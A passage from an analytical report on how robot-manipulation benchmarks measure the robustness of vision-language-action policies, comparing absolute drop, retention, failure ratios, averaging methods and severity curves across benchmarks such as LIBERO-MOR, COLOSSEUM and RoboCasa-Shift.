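Benchmarks differ in whether they report retention alongside the absolute drop. LIBERO-Plus (Fei et al.) prints the absolute drop under each success rate. LIBERO-MOR (Chen et al.) reports both and advises readers to consider the clean rate alongside retention. IndustrialVLA-Bench (Wang et al.) defines both, but its main robustness table has only the drop. ImageNet-C's relative mCE also starts from a subtraction, but then divides by AlexNet's rise in error.

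The COLOSSEUM leaderboard uses percentage change, which is the relative drop with a minus sign. Pumacay and colleagues ask every participant to train on 100 unperturbed demonstrations for each of the 20 tasks, so nobody can gain by training on the perturbations. Participants then run the fixed test episodes for each factor. But the rules they list don't require a minimum clean success rate.

### Seven policies in different orders

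The overall LIBERO-MOR results show how the choice of measure affects a ranking. The last column (own calculation) gives each policy's failure rate under perturbation divided by its clean failure rate.

| Policy | Clean (%) | Perturbed (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Retention (%) | Failures multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 34.3 | 64.6 | 12.4 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 62.3 | 9.0 |
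| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 35.7 | 62.1 | 6.9 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 60.4 | 8.5 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 52.3 | 10.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 43.9 | 52.6 | 6.8 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 50.2 | 2.9 |

π0.5 has both the smallest drop and the highest retention. Below it the orders differ. TBD-VLA keeps a slightly larger share of its clean success than CogACT but loses slightly more points. AVA-VLA is last by points lost, while UniVLA is last by retention.

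The two measures can disagree because the absolute drop equals clean success × (1 − retention). If two policies keep the same share of their clean success, the one with the higher clean success loses more points. TBD-VLA loses more points than CogACT because its clean success is 1.6 per cent higher in relative terms, while its relative drop is only 0.6 per cent lower (own calculation).

This disagreement depends on a single episode. Each policy ran 200 clean episodes, so one episode changes C by half a point. One more clean failure by either CogACT or TBD-VLA would put that policy ahead on both measures (own calculation). UniVLA is a more reliable example because its clean success is 13.5 points below the next lowest.

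A policy can also have a larger drop and lower retention than another but still succeed more often under perturbation. AVA-VLA has a larger drop and lower retention than OpenVLA-OFT, yet it succeeds more often in both clean and perturbed episodes. Someone choosing between the two on these average success rates has no reason to pick OpenVLA-OFT.

The choice of metric hardly matters when clean scores are close together. The six policies in IndustrialVLA-Bench have clean averages within 1.6 points of each other. Their retention ranges from 88.4 per cent for π0.5 to 73.2 per cent for FastWAM, and ranking them by retention, absolute drop or perturbed success gives the same order (own calculation). Most current policies score close to the maximum on LIBERO, so the choice matters less there than on harder benchmarks, where clean scores vary more.

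Any fault in the clean runs also affects both drop and retention, and such a fault may have caused the unexplained losses at the mildest LIBERO-MOR settings.

### What would an equally robust but weaker policy score?

Each measure contains an assumption about how a policy's starting level affects its losses. π0.5 falls from 97.0 per cent success to 62.7 per cent under perturbation. An equally robust policy with UniVLA's clean success of 79.0 per cent would score 44.7 per cent under perturbation if equally robust policies lose the same number of points, and about 51 per cent if they keep the same share of their clean success. UniVLA scores 39.7 per cent, which is 5 points below the first figure and 11 below the second (own calculation).

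Neither assumption is obviously right. An absolute drop of 34 points means 34 extra failures in every 100 attempts. If each failure takes up five minutes of a worker's time, that adds 170 minutes of work per 100 attempts. Retention suits someone who wants to know what fraction of a robot's output will survive a change, and it may also carry over better from simulation to real robots.

Morgan and colleagues tested that last possibility for Colosseum V2 with one policy, five tasks and seven conditions, running 20 real trials for each of the 35 pairs of task and condition. Simulated and real success rates agreed only moderately across the pairs (R² = 0.49). After dividing the rates by clean success, they found an average difference of 12.3 percentage points between simulation and hardware, and they conclude that simulation preserves the relative effects of perturbations well. The evidence for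 this is weaker than it sounds, because R² and an average difference are not comparable statistics and the paper gives no average difference for the undivided rates.

### Successes and failures give different ratios

Suppose one policy's success rate falls from 98 to 96 per cent and another's from 50 to 49. Both retain about 98 per cent of their successes. But the better policy's failures double, from 2 to 4 per cent, while the other's rise by only one fiftieth, from 50 to 51 per cent. Retention doesn't capture this difference, which matters a great deal to a factory that has to send someone to the robot after every failure.

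The failure ratio is

(1 − S) / (1 − C)

and in LIBERO-MOR it nearly turns the ranking upside down. π0.5, the best policy by retention, is worst, with failures multiplied by 12.4. UniVLA, the worst by retention, is best at 2.9. It would be silly to conclude that UniVLA is the most robust of the seven, since it fails more often than any of the others in both conditions. Its failures can't multiply by much when it already fails in 21 per cent of clean episodes. If they multiplied by 12.4, as π0.5's do, UniVLA would fail 261 per cent of the time.

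Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, treat the two outcomes symmetrically. Dividing perturbed odds by clean odds avoids impossible predictions of this kind, but UniVLA still ranks first of the seven (own calculation). The order depends on which ratio a researcher picks, and a reader who sees only retention would not know that.

### Dividing before or after averaging

A benchmark with several tasks can average the success rates and then divide, or divide for each task and then average the ratios. If a policy falls from 90 to 45 per cent on one task and stays at 10 per cent on another, the ratio of averages is (45 + 10) / (90 + 10) = 55 per cent, while the average of ratios is (50 + 100) / 2 = 75 per cent.

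The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the task retentions, with each task weighted by its clean success. Here the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55, so this ratio mostly describes the tasks that the policy is already good at. The average of ratios counts every task equally, including those where the clean rate is based on one or two successes.

The ratio of averages and the average of ratios can differ greatly on real data. RVT, a policy that works from reconstructed 3D views, averages 43.6 per cent success over the 20 COLOSSEUM tasks and 30.0 per cent when the table changes colour. The ratio of these averages is 69 per cent. The average of the per-task ratios, over the 16 tasks with any clean success, is 138 per cent, which would mean that changing the table's colour helps (own calculation from the published task results).

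Two tasks produce most of that figure. RVT's success rate rises from 4 to 36 per cent in a hockey task, a ratio of 9, and from 4 to 16 per cent in placing a square on a peg, a ratio of 4. Each task has 25 episodes, so a clean rate of 4 per cent is a single success. Without these two tasks, the average of ratios is 65 per cent, close to the ratio of averages.

Chen and colleagues state that they use the ratio of averages for each policy. Pumacay and colleagues describe a percentage change in task-averaged success, which suggests the same method, though their wording is not entirely clear. Whether averaging or dividing comes first matters only when the denominators differ, as they do between tasks and between policies.

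### Policies with little to lose

A policy's drop in percentage points can't exceed its starting success rate. In LIBERO-Plus, the success rate of the original OpenVLA, a predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT, falls from 76.5 to 1.1 per cent when the camera moves, while that of π0 falls from 94.2 to 15.8. OpenVLA has the smaller drop, 75.4 points against 78.4, although it almost never succeeds afterwards. Retention ranks the two sensibly, at 1.4 per cent for OpenVLA and 16.8 for π0 (own calculation).

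Retention is a poor measure of robustness when clean success is very low. MVP, an older policy with a pretrained image encoder, succeeds in only 3.4 per cent of clean COLOSSEUM episodes. With distracting objects on the table, it succeeds in 3.8 per cent, a relative gain of 12 per cent. PerAct, which builds a 3D grid of the scene, falls from 34.5 to 27.1 per cent, a relative loss of 21 per cent (own calculation). A ranking by percentage change puts MVP above PerAct on this factor, although PerAct succeeds about seven times as often with the distractors present.

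Pumacay and colleagues suggest that MVP copes with distractors because its encoder saw cluttered real-world images in pretraining. The task results give little support for this. With distractors, MVP's success rate rises from 8 to 40 per cent at closing a laptop but falls from 40 to 8 per cent at closing a box. Overall, it gains about two successes in 500 episodes.

The test that applies every perturbation at once has the same problem. VoxPoser, which uses a language model to plan movements without training on the tasks, can do only two of the 20 tasks. Its average success rate rises from 5.4 to 6.0 per cent under the perturbations, while PerAct's falls from 34.5 to 7.2 per cent, a relative drop of 79 per cent (own calculation). PerAct succeeds more often both before and after, but the percentage change makes it look far more fragile than VoxPoser.

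Retention is undefined when clean success is zero, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. MVP never succeeds on any of the four tasks in which COLOSSEUM varies friction and mass, so Pumacay and colleagues mark its entries for those factors as undefined. Leaving such entries out of an average would mean scoring policies on different sets of factors.

Low retention in a strong policy may also come from its extra skill. In an invented example, policy A succeeds in 50 of 100 clean episodes, all easy ones, and in 40 of the same 50 under perturbation. Policy B matches A on every easy episode and also succeeds in 40 harder ones when clean and 20 of those under perturbation. A's retention is 80 per cent, and B's is 60 out of 90, or 67 per cent. B does at least as well as A in every episode, but its retention is lower because its additional successes are more fragile. If harder episodes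 generally leave less margin for error, retention will tend to understate the robustness of capable policies.

### When a policy ignores the instruction

In Colosseum V2, rewording the instruction without changing its meaning lowers the success rate on single-arm tasks by 0.28 for ACT, the small policy without pretraining, and by 19.16 for π0.5. Morgan and colleagues print these figures as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points, averaged over tasks with at least 10 per cent clean success. For the two-arm tasks, the paper gives π0.5's loss under rewording as 24.0 per cent in one paragraph and 63.6 per cent in the next, and labels only the larger figure as relative.

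ACT probably ignores the instruction text, since it barely reacts when the instruction is missing or wrong. This would explain why it looks almost perfectly robust to language by either measure. If a policy's actions don't depend on the instruction, S = C for every wording and retention is 100 per cent.

ACT's history makes this explanation plausible. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) describes the original ACT as a vision-only policy for a single task. Morgan and colleagues added an instruction input and trained one ACT model on many tasks. If each task has its own recognizable objects, the policy could learn to identify the task from the image without using the instruction.

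π0.5 clearly does use the instruction. On the two-arm tasks its relative loss grows from 63.6 per cent with a rewording to 72.2 with no instruction, 87.8 with another task's instruction and 91.2 with random words. A large loss is a fault in the first case but is correct behaviour when the instruction names another task, because success still means completing the original one. Averaging these four losses into one language score would therefore mix results that should be low with one that should be high.

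Fei and colleagues found the same pattern in other policies. Across the policies in LIBERO-Plus, changes to the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop of the seven factors, 25.3 points. To find out why, they gave the policies an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the LIBERO-Object suite as it had with the original instruction, and its performance dropped a lot only on the suite of long tasks.

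They then changed the goal itself, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped to nearly zero, and the policies tended to keep picking up the original object. A test of language robustness needs both rewordings, which should leave the policy's behavior unchanged, and new goals, which should change it.

Instructions can affect OpenVLA-OFT's actions, since its success fell to 0.5 per cent or less when Chen and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to the original instruction. Their version was trained on all four LIBERO suites together, whereas the one in the LIBERO-Plus test may have been trained on each suite separately, which would make the task easier to identify from the picture. Another possibility is that long, unfamiliar text disrupts the policy in a way that an empty instruction does not.

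Ignoring an input is sometimes the right thing to do. When Fei and colleagues replaced the scene camera's image with a black frame, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of episodes. With both images black, success was close to zero. Changes in lighting mainly affect the scene camera, so relying on the wrist camera gives these policies some protection against them. But when the same scene allows several tasks, no other input can replace the instruction.

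### Screening tasks and matching episodes

One remedy for weak starting scores is to test robustness only on tasks that a policy can already do. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboCasa-Shift* for long household tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as washing lettuce or putting a pan in the sink to soak. They ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 ten times on each of 16 candidate tasks and rejected any task with three successes or fewer. They ran the rest ten more times and kept those with at least 12 successes across all 20 runs. They fixed these thresholds before seeing any results under perturbation.

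Only four tasks passed, and a fifth missed by one success. Of 40 clean episodes on the four tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in one and π0 in two, so Wang, Liu and colleagues did not test these two policies under perturbation. The screening prevented meaningless ratios but left one policy with no other to compare it with. A looser threshold, such as the 10 per cent in Colosseum V2, keeps more tasks but makes the ratios noisier. If each policy has its own list of passing tasks, the policies' averages also cover different tasks.

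Screening can also make the measured clean success of the chosen tasks a little too high, because a task is more likely to pass if the policy gets lucky in its 20 episodes. Fresh clean runs after screening would remove this bias. In RoboCasa-Shift, the four tasks had 59 successes in 80 screening episodes, and the clean runs in the main experiment also had 59 in 80. If these are the same episodes, the reported drops are probably slightly too large.

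RoboCasa-Shift also matches its episodes. Each perturbed episode has a clean twin with the same scene, object positions, starting state and random seed for the policy, so the perturbation is the only deliberate difference. Every pair then has one of four outcomes, and the absolute drop depends on the two in which the result changes:

C − S = (successes that became failures − failures that became successes) / number of pairs

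The table shows five of the twelve conditions, each with 80 pairs. Level 1 is the mildest and level 3 the strongest. The last two columns, calculated for this report, show retention and the share of the 59 clean successes whose twin also succeeded.

| Condition | Absolute drop (points) | Became failures | Became successes | Retention (%) | Clean successes kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle, level 1 | 0.0 | 4 | 4 | 100 | 93 |
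| Lighting, level 2 | −2.5 | 5 | 7 | 103 | 92 |
| Robot position, level 1 | 7.5 | 14 | 8 | 90 | 76 |
| Blur, level 1 | 18.8 | 22 | 7 | 75 | 63 |
| Blur, level 3 | 73.8 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the camera was turned by up to 2 degrees, 8 of the 80 outcomes changed, as four successes became failures and four failures became successes. These changes cancel out, so the drop is zero and retention is 100 per cent. Someone looking only at the averages would conclude that the camera change had no effect.

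Wang, Liu and colleagues warn that a failure turning into a success under perturbation does not mean the perturbation improved robustness. By the same reasoning, a success turning into a failure need not mean that the perturbation made the task harder. When the gripper barely catches or barely misses the bowl, almost any small difference can change the result. A useful control would be to rerun the clean episodes with another random seed and count how many outcomes change.

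Equal drops in success can also come from different kinds of failure. Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees and applying the mildest blur each lowered success by 18.8 points. Wang, Liu and colleagues tracked milestones within each task, such as getting the pan into the sink. Among the episodes that newly failed, 4 of 21 (19.0 per cent) under the camera change and 8 of 22 (36.4 per cent) under blur ended before the first milestone. This suggests that blur stops the policy earlier, but the samples are small.

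### Effective robustness

Screening and matching don't answer the question of how a policy with one clean score should compare with a policy that has another. Taori and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this from data in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They plotted the accuracy of many image classifiers on a changed test set against their accuracy on the standard one and fitted a trend to ordinary models. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that trend:

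effective robustness(p) = S(p) − β(C(p))

Here β(C) is the perturbed score that the trend predicts for a model with clean score C. If a model does better on both test sets only because it is better in general, it lies on the trend and its effective robustness is zero. The absolute drop and retention each assume a fixed relationship between C and S, whereas effective robustness estimates it from other models' scores.

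The method needs many models with a wide range of clean scores, which robot benchmarks don't have yet. In LIBERO-MOR, six of the seven policies have clean scores between 92.5 and 97.0 per cent. A straight line fitted to those six predicts from UniVLA's clean score that UniVLA, the seventh, should succeed in about 12 per cent of perturbed episodes. It succeeds in 39.7 per cent, which would put it 27 points above the trend and make it by far the most robust policy in the table. With a line fitted on the log-odds scale, as in the image study, the prediction is about 35 per cent and UniVLA is only 4 points above it (own calculation).

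UniVLA is also last by retention, so we can't tell from these results whether it is unusually fragile or just less skilled. The other six policies are too closely spaced to establish the shape of the trend 13 points below them. Including UniVLA in the fit doesn't help much, because a policy so far from the others pulls the fitted line toward itself and so naturally lies close to it.

IndustrialVLA-Bench is even less suitable. Its clean scores span 1.6 points, and Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.37 between clean success and success under non-language perturbations. They note that six policies are too few for this to be statistically significant. Researchers could widen the range of clean scores by testing versions of each policy saved earlier in training, but a half-trained policy may fail for different reasons than a finished one.

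A simpler option is to compare policies with equal clean scores. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeed in 95.0 per cent of clean LIBERO-MOR episodes, but under perturbation they succeed in 57.4 and 49.7 per cent respectively. GR00T-N1.7 scores better on the drop, retention, the failure ratio and distance from any trend line, because at equal clean success all of these depend only on the perturbed success rate S.

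## What does a curve of success against severity add?

A severity curve plots a policy's success rate against the strength of one perturbation. It distinguishes a policy that gets slightly worse at every level from one that works well up to some point and then fails completely, though both can have the same average over the levels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, gives the basic reason for testing several levels: the same corruption can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength.

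### Four numbers from one curve

The clean condition sits at 0 on the horizontal axis, followed by levels 1 to L. For one policy and one factor, let C be clean success and S₁ to S_L the success rates at the levels. Benchmarks can reduce the curve to a single number in several ways:

- The mean over levels is M = (S₁ + … + S_L) / L. The clean rate plays no part in it.
- The normalised area under the curve joins neighbouring points with straight lines and divides the area below them by the width L. By the trapezoid rule, A = (C/2 + S₁ + … + S_{L−1} + S_L/2) / L.
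- The threshold level is the hardest level that a policy passes before its success first falls below a set bar.
- The slope is the average change per level, (S_L − S₁) / (L − 1).

LIBERO-MOR uses the mean. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the area for fine manipulation tasks, such as grasping a particular part of an object, with the clean condition and three levels of changed lighting or viewpoint. Cui and colleagues use the threshold level for LIBERO-RIG, with two alternative criteria: an 80 per cent success rate, or 90 per cent of the policy's own clean success rate.

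The table shows all four metrics for curves from LIBERO-MOR, using a success rate of 50 per cent as the bar for the threshold. Chen and colleagues published the success rates, and the last four columns were calculated for this report.

| Policy and factor | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean | Area | Threshold level | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA, ambiguous instruction | 79.0 | 37.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.3 | 44.3 | none | +0.3 |
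| TBD-VLA, missing joint and hand readings | 95.5 | 68.0 | 39.5 | 0.5 | 36.0 | 51.8 | 1 | −33.8 |
| π0.5, motion blur | 97.0 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 49.4 | 1 | −32.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, distractor instruction | 92.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 | none | −0.3 |
| π0.5, extra objects | 97.0 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 3 | +8.8 |

The first two rows have nearly the same mean, 37.3 and 36.0 per cent, but the policies behave very differently. UniVLA succeeds a little more than a third of the time however much detail the instruction has lost. TBD-VLA succeeds in about two thirds of episodes when a few sensor readings are missing and almost never when all of them are. It could therefore be used on a robot whose sensors drop an occasional reading, but not on one whose sensor cable might come loose.

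The area does separate the two rows, but in a questionable direction. Rearranging the formulas gives

A = M + (C − S_L) / (2L)

so the area is the mean plus a share of the total fall from clean to the strongest level. Of two policies with the same clean success and the same mean, the one that does worse at the strongest level gets the larger area. The clean rate also props up hopeless cases. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in two of 600 episodes with distractor instructions, yet its area is 15.8 per cent, nearly all of it from the clean episodes.

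For π0.5 under motion blur, the area is 49.4 per cent and the plain mean is 33.3 per cent. The mean is the expected success rate if each of the three levels comes up equally often, and the area is roughly the expected rate if the blur can take any strength from zero to the maximum. A paper has to state which one it reports, because a difference of 16 points is larger than most differences between policies.

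Even when a paper states its formula, the published numbers may not match it. Xu and colleagues define their area by the trapezoid rule, and their text includes the values 71.00, 69.25, 75.25, 84.50 and 62.00 per cent. If the underlying success rates are whole percentages, like those they quote for these tasks, the trapezoid rule can't produce 69.25 or 75.25, but a plain average of the clean rate and the rates at the three severity levels can produce all five values (own calculation). The two formulas often give similar results, for example 49.3 instead of 49.4 for π0.5 under motion blur, but they would differ by 3.5 points for UniVLA in the first row.

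The slope measures only the change in success after level 1. OpenVLA-OFT's slope under distractor instructions is almost zero because its success rate is already near zero at level 1. With three equally spaced levels, fitting a straight line by least squares gives the same slope as the formula above, so the middle level doesn't affect the slope.

A threshold level is the easiest of the four to act on, since it is the strongest condition that a policy can tolerate, but a small difference in success can move it by a level. Averaged over eight policies and all 11 factors, success in LIBERO-RIG is 93.2 per cent in clean conditions and 91.4, 84.5, 76.7, 59.1 and 50.9 per cent at levels 1 to 5. If policies must keep 90 per cent of their clean success, or 83.9 per cent here, the threshold is level 2. It would be level 1 if success at level 2 were one percentage point lower (own calculation).

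### The shapes that curves take

Many curves decline gradually. When commands reach the arm one, three and five control steps late, π0.5 succeeds in 72.5, 63.5 and 35.0 per cent of LIBERO-MOR episodes. Delay lowers success for all seven policies, and at the longest delay they keep between 15.7 and 44.5 per cent of their clean success.

Other curves stay high and then drop suddenly. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on one LIBERO suite at four severity levels. The levels combine brightness changes, noise and image shifts, and from level 2 square patches also cover part of the image. Each policy ran 600 episodes per level. The success rates below are in per cent, and the last two columns were calculated for this report.

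| Policy | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean, levels 1–4 | Mean, levels 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 0.7 | 63.4 | 28.7 |
| UniVLA | 96.2 | 95.7 | 69.7 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 44.1 | 5.5 |
| OpenVLA | 76.2 | 83.7 | 68.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 39.7 | 3.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67.3 | 65.0 | 52.2 | 32.0 | 1.3 | 37.6 | 16.7 |

A test that stopped at level 2 would make π0.5 look practically immune to this kind of damage, and a test at level 4 alone would make all four policies look useless. The full curves show the severity at which each policy begins to fail often, and how the policies' ranking changes with severity. OpenVLA-OFT ranks last in clean conditions but second at level 3, where it succeeds almost three times as often as UniVLA.

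Some policies already fail at the mildest setting, level 1. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction lowers AVA-VLA's success rate to 1.5 per cent in LIBERO-MOR, and the mildest motion blur lowers UniVLA's to 4.0 per cent. These results show only that the policies break somewhere below level 1, so testing weaker versions of the change would be more informative than adding stronger ones.

Success can also rise as severity increases. Of π0.5's 22 curves in LIBERO-MOR, nine go up at some step, all but one by four points or less (own count). Chen and colleagues suggest possible reasons for small reversals, including chance, interactions with particular tasks and lucky side effects of a perturbation on the arm's path. In RoboCasa-Shift, turning the camera by up to 10 degrees lowered success by 13.8 points, less than the 18.8 lost at up to 6 degrees. Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the random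 direction of each turn the same at every level, so the stronger setting was a larger version of the weaker one. But the two results differ by a net four episodes out of 80, and success fell steadily on one of the four tasks, soaking a pan, so this is weak evidence that a larger turn is easier to cope with.

The exception among π0.5's curves is harder to explain by chance. Its success rises from 75.5 per cent with one extra object to 82.0 with three and 93.0 with five, a gain of 35 episodes in 200 from the first level to the last. All seven policies do better with five extra objects than with three. It is hard to see why more clutter would help seven differently built policies, so the cause may be how the benchmark generates these scenes. Chen and colleagues place the objects so that they don't collide with anything. One guess is that placement sometimes fails when there is little room left,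 so that some of the most cluttered scenes contain fewer objects than intended.

### Wear, payload and temperature in RoboStress

Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, test faults in the arm itself with a benchmark called RoboStress. It simulates four effects in each joint: friction, play in the gears, flexing under load, and errors in how the controller compensates for gravity. Lee and colleagues combine these into seven scenarios, such as a heavy payload or worn joints. Each scenario has five levels, and every affected parameter w moves in equal steps from a mild to a full setting:

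wₖ = w₁ + (k − 1)/4 × (w₅ − w₁)

With a heavy payload, for example, the gravity error rises from 2 to 4 times its normal size in steps of 0.5, and joint stiffness falls from a half to a fifth of normal.

The paper's numerical results by severity level are for π0.5 with the paper's own addition, which adjusts the policy during testing according to the difference between commanded and actual movement. In clean conditions, this version succeeds in 95.8 per cent of episodes. The slopes in the table were calculated for this report.

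| Scenario | Level 1 | Level 5 | Slope (points per level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy payload | 84.3 | 56.8 | −6.9 |
| Temperature change, friction | 65.2 | 60.5 | −1.2 |
| Temperature change, play in the gears | 92.4 | 84.8 | −1.9 |

Measured by the change between levels 1 and 5, the heavy payload is the most sensitive scenario and the two temperature scenarios are the least, as Lee and colleagues say. But at level 1, raised friction already lowers success by 30.6 points, compared with 11.5 for the payload.

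The friction curve is flat partly because its levels cover a narrow range. At level 1, friction is 1.5 times normal throughout the episode, and at level 5 it climbs from 1.5 times to twice normal by the end. Play in the gears, by comparison, starts at 5 times normal and climbs to 15 at level 5. If Lee and colleagues had started the friction levels just above normal, much of the loss would presumably have appeared as slope.

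The curves are more useful for seeing where the adjustment method helps. Under a heavy payload, its advantage over plain π0.5 grows with severity, and at full strength its success rate is 56.8 per cent against 44.1 per cent. In the temperature scenarios, the advantage stays about the same across levels. Averages over the levels would show a gain in both cases, but not that the method helps more under heavier loads.

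### Levels are ranks

As with ImageNet-C's severities, a level number gives only the order of the settings within one factor, as Wang, Liu and colleagues state for RoboCasa-Shift. Level numbers aren't comparable between benchmarks either. The strongest camera change is a turn of up to 10 degrees in RoboCasa-Shift, and a turn of up to 15 degrees plus a shift of up to 5 centimetres in LIBERO-MOR.

Areas and slopes nevertheless treat the severity levels as equally spaced, which can affect how two corruptions compare. π0.5's success under defocus blur is 72.5, 27.0 and 0.0 per cent at the three levels, which gives an area of 49.3, almost the same as the 49.4 for motion blur. But the motion blur settings are streaks of 5, 9 and 15 pixels, and the defocus settings are blur radii of 0.5, 1.7 and 4.0 pixels. Spacing the same results by these settings, with no blur as a streak of one pixel or a radius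 of zero, gives areas of 44.9 for motion blur and 33.3 for defocus blur, a gap of more than 11 points (own calculation).

Physical settings may not be the right way to space severities, because a pixel of streak isn't equivalent to a pixel of radius. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) proposes a common scale for image classifiers. It scores a classifier over a continuous range of visual change from 0 to 1, rather than at a few preselected settings, and finds that ImageNet-C's five severities cover that range unevenly and differently for each corruption. Such a scale would help with cameras, but it has no obvious equivalent for late commands or reworded instructions. Equal visual changes also may not be equally harmful to a robot.

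In some factors, the levels differ in the kind of change as well as its strength. Level 1 of LIBERO-MOR's missing-readings factor removes a tenth of the readings and replaces them with the previous value. Levels 2 and 3 remove half and all of the readings, respectively, and replace them with zeros. TBD-VLA's fall from 68.0 to 39.5 per cent could come from losing more readings or from receiving zeros, which the policy may treat as a real arm position. In LIBERO-RIG, the five settings for the control rate are 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 commands per second, compared with 20 in training. They are ordered by how far they depart from 20, but they alternate between too fast and too slow. Cui and colleagues therefore read this factor by rate instead of by level.

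The same severity level can even corrupt the image more for one policy than for another. Lin and colleagues used patches of a fixed size in pixels, but the images were smaller for OpenVLA and UniVLA than for the other two policies. The three patches at level 4 could therefore cover up to 38 per cent of the image for OpenVLA and UniVLA, and up to 29 per cent for the other two (own calculation).

Comparing policies on one factor is safer than comparing factors. If one policy's curve is above another's at every point, including the clean one, the area under it is larger however the severity levels are spaced. If the curves cross, which policy has the larger area can depend on the spacing.

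### Leaving out levels

Dropping the mild levels lowers a score and can change the order of the policies. In the table from Lin and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT has the lowest mean over all four levels but is second over levels 3 and 4 alone. Fu and colleagues dropped levels 1 and 2 for StableVLA. Doing the same to the LIBERO-RIG averages would lower the mean over levels from 72.5 to 62.2 per cent (own calculation), although the policies would be no less robust.

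Benchmarks with only one or two settings per factor avoid the question of spacing, but their results depend even more on which settings they use. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests each event at two fixed settings. Across its 14 trained policies, each policy's largest gap in success rate between an event's two settings ranges from 12.2 to 36.4 points. A benchmark with only one of those settings could report a very different success rate for that event, depending on which one it included.

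### The unexplained loss at LIBERO-MOR's mildest settings

π0.5's fall from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent under barely visible JPEG compression is part of a wider pattern. None of the 22 factors leaves the policy above 76.0 per cent at level 1, and 14 of them leave it between 70.5 and 76.0 (own count).

Other benchmarks show much smaller losses. Average success in LIBERO-RIG falls by only 1.8 points at level 1. In LIBERO-MOR, image noise alone at the mildest setting coincides with a loss of 23 points, whereas π0.5 lost 0.9 points in tests by Lin and colleagues that combined about four times as much noise with changes in brightness and position.

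Chen and colleagues comment on the initial drop but don't explain it. One possible cause is their limit of 220 control steps for every episode (own observation). Lee and colleagues use 220 steps for only one of the four LIBERO suites, and 280, 300 and 520 for the others. The demonstrations for the long tasks last 276 steps on average, according to *PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026). A policy working at that pace would therefore run out of time on most of the long tasks, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. If it failed all the long tasks, its success rate could not exceed 75 per cent.

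π0.5's mildest results cluster close to that level, and other policies show a similar limit. Excluding the extra-objects factor, π0.5, TBD-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T-N1.7 and UniVLA each have a best result between 72 and 79 per cent of their clean success (own calculation).

However, the time limit should apply to the clean episodes too. π0.5 failed in only six of its 200 clean episodes, so it must have completed at least 44 of the 50 long ones. The time limit can explain the pattern only if the clean episodes, and many of those with five extra objects, somehow ran for longer. Chen and colleagues disclose that some perturbed episodes for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT came from an older version of the episode list, but the other policies show similar losses. The success rates for each suite, which they say accompany the paper as data files, should settle the question. If the long tasks almost always fail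 even under the mildest perturbations, the time limit is the likely cause.

A common loss of this kind would lower every retention figure in LIBERO-MOR. π0.5's overall retention of 64.6 per cent would be about 84 per cent if measured from a clean rate of 75 per cent (own calculation). The threshold level would become useless, because with the bar at 80 per cent π0.5 fails at level 1 of all 22 factors, including extra objects, where it scores 82.0 and 93.0 per cent at higher levels. Slopes would be less affected because they leave out the clean rate.

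## Which summaries hide a collapse under one factor?

The average success rate can hide a collapse under one factor. If a benchmark gives n factors equal weight and a policy's success on one of them falls from S to zero, the average falls by only S/n. π0.5 averages 62.7 per cent over the 22 factors of LIBERO-MOR, so if its success on a typical factor fell to zero, its average would drop by about 2.8 points. It would still rank first, because it leads the next policy, TBD-VLA, by 3.2 points (own calculation).

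A failure at a single severity level is even harder to see, since one of the 66 cells contributes less than a point. A collapse under one factor is easier to see when there are fewer factors. OpenVLA-OFT averages 72.9 per cent over the seven factors of LIBERO-Plus, and a drop to zero on a typical factor would lower that average by 10.4 points.

### Compensation

People who build composite indicators, such as country rankings, call it compensation when a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) has separate sections on additive, geometric and non-compensatory methods. An additive score such as the mean allows full compensation. With equal weights, ten points gained under image noise cancel ten points lost under blur, even if the policy's score under blur falls to zero. A geometric mean allows less compensation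 as the weak score approaches zero, and a minimum allows none.

Letting a high score on one factor offset a low score on another is reasonable if a robot meets all the conditions in turn and every failure is equally serious, because then only the total number of failures matters. It makes less sense if the robot will spend months in one condition. For example, if its camera is out of focus all that time, its policy's skill with reworded instructions doesn't help.

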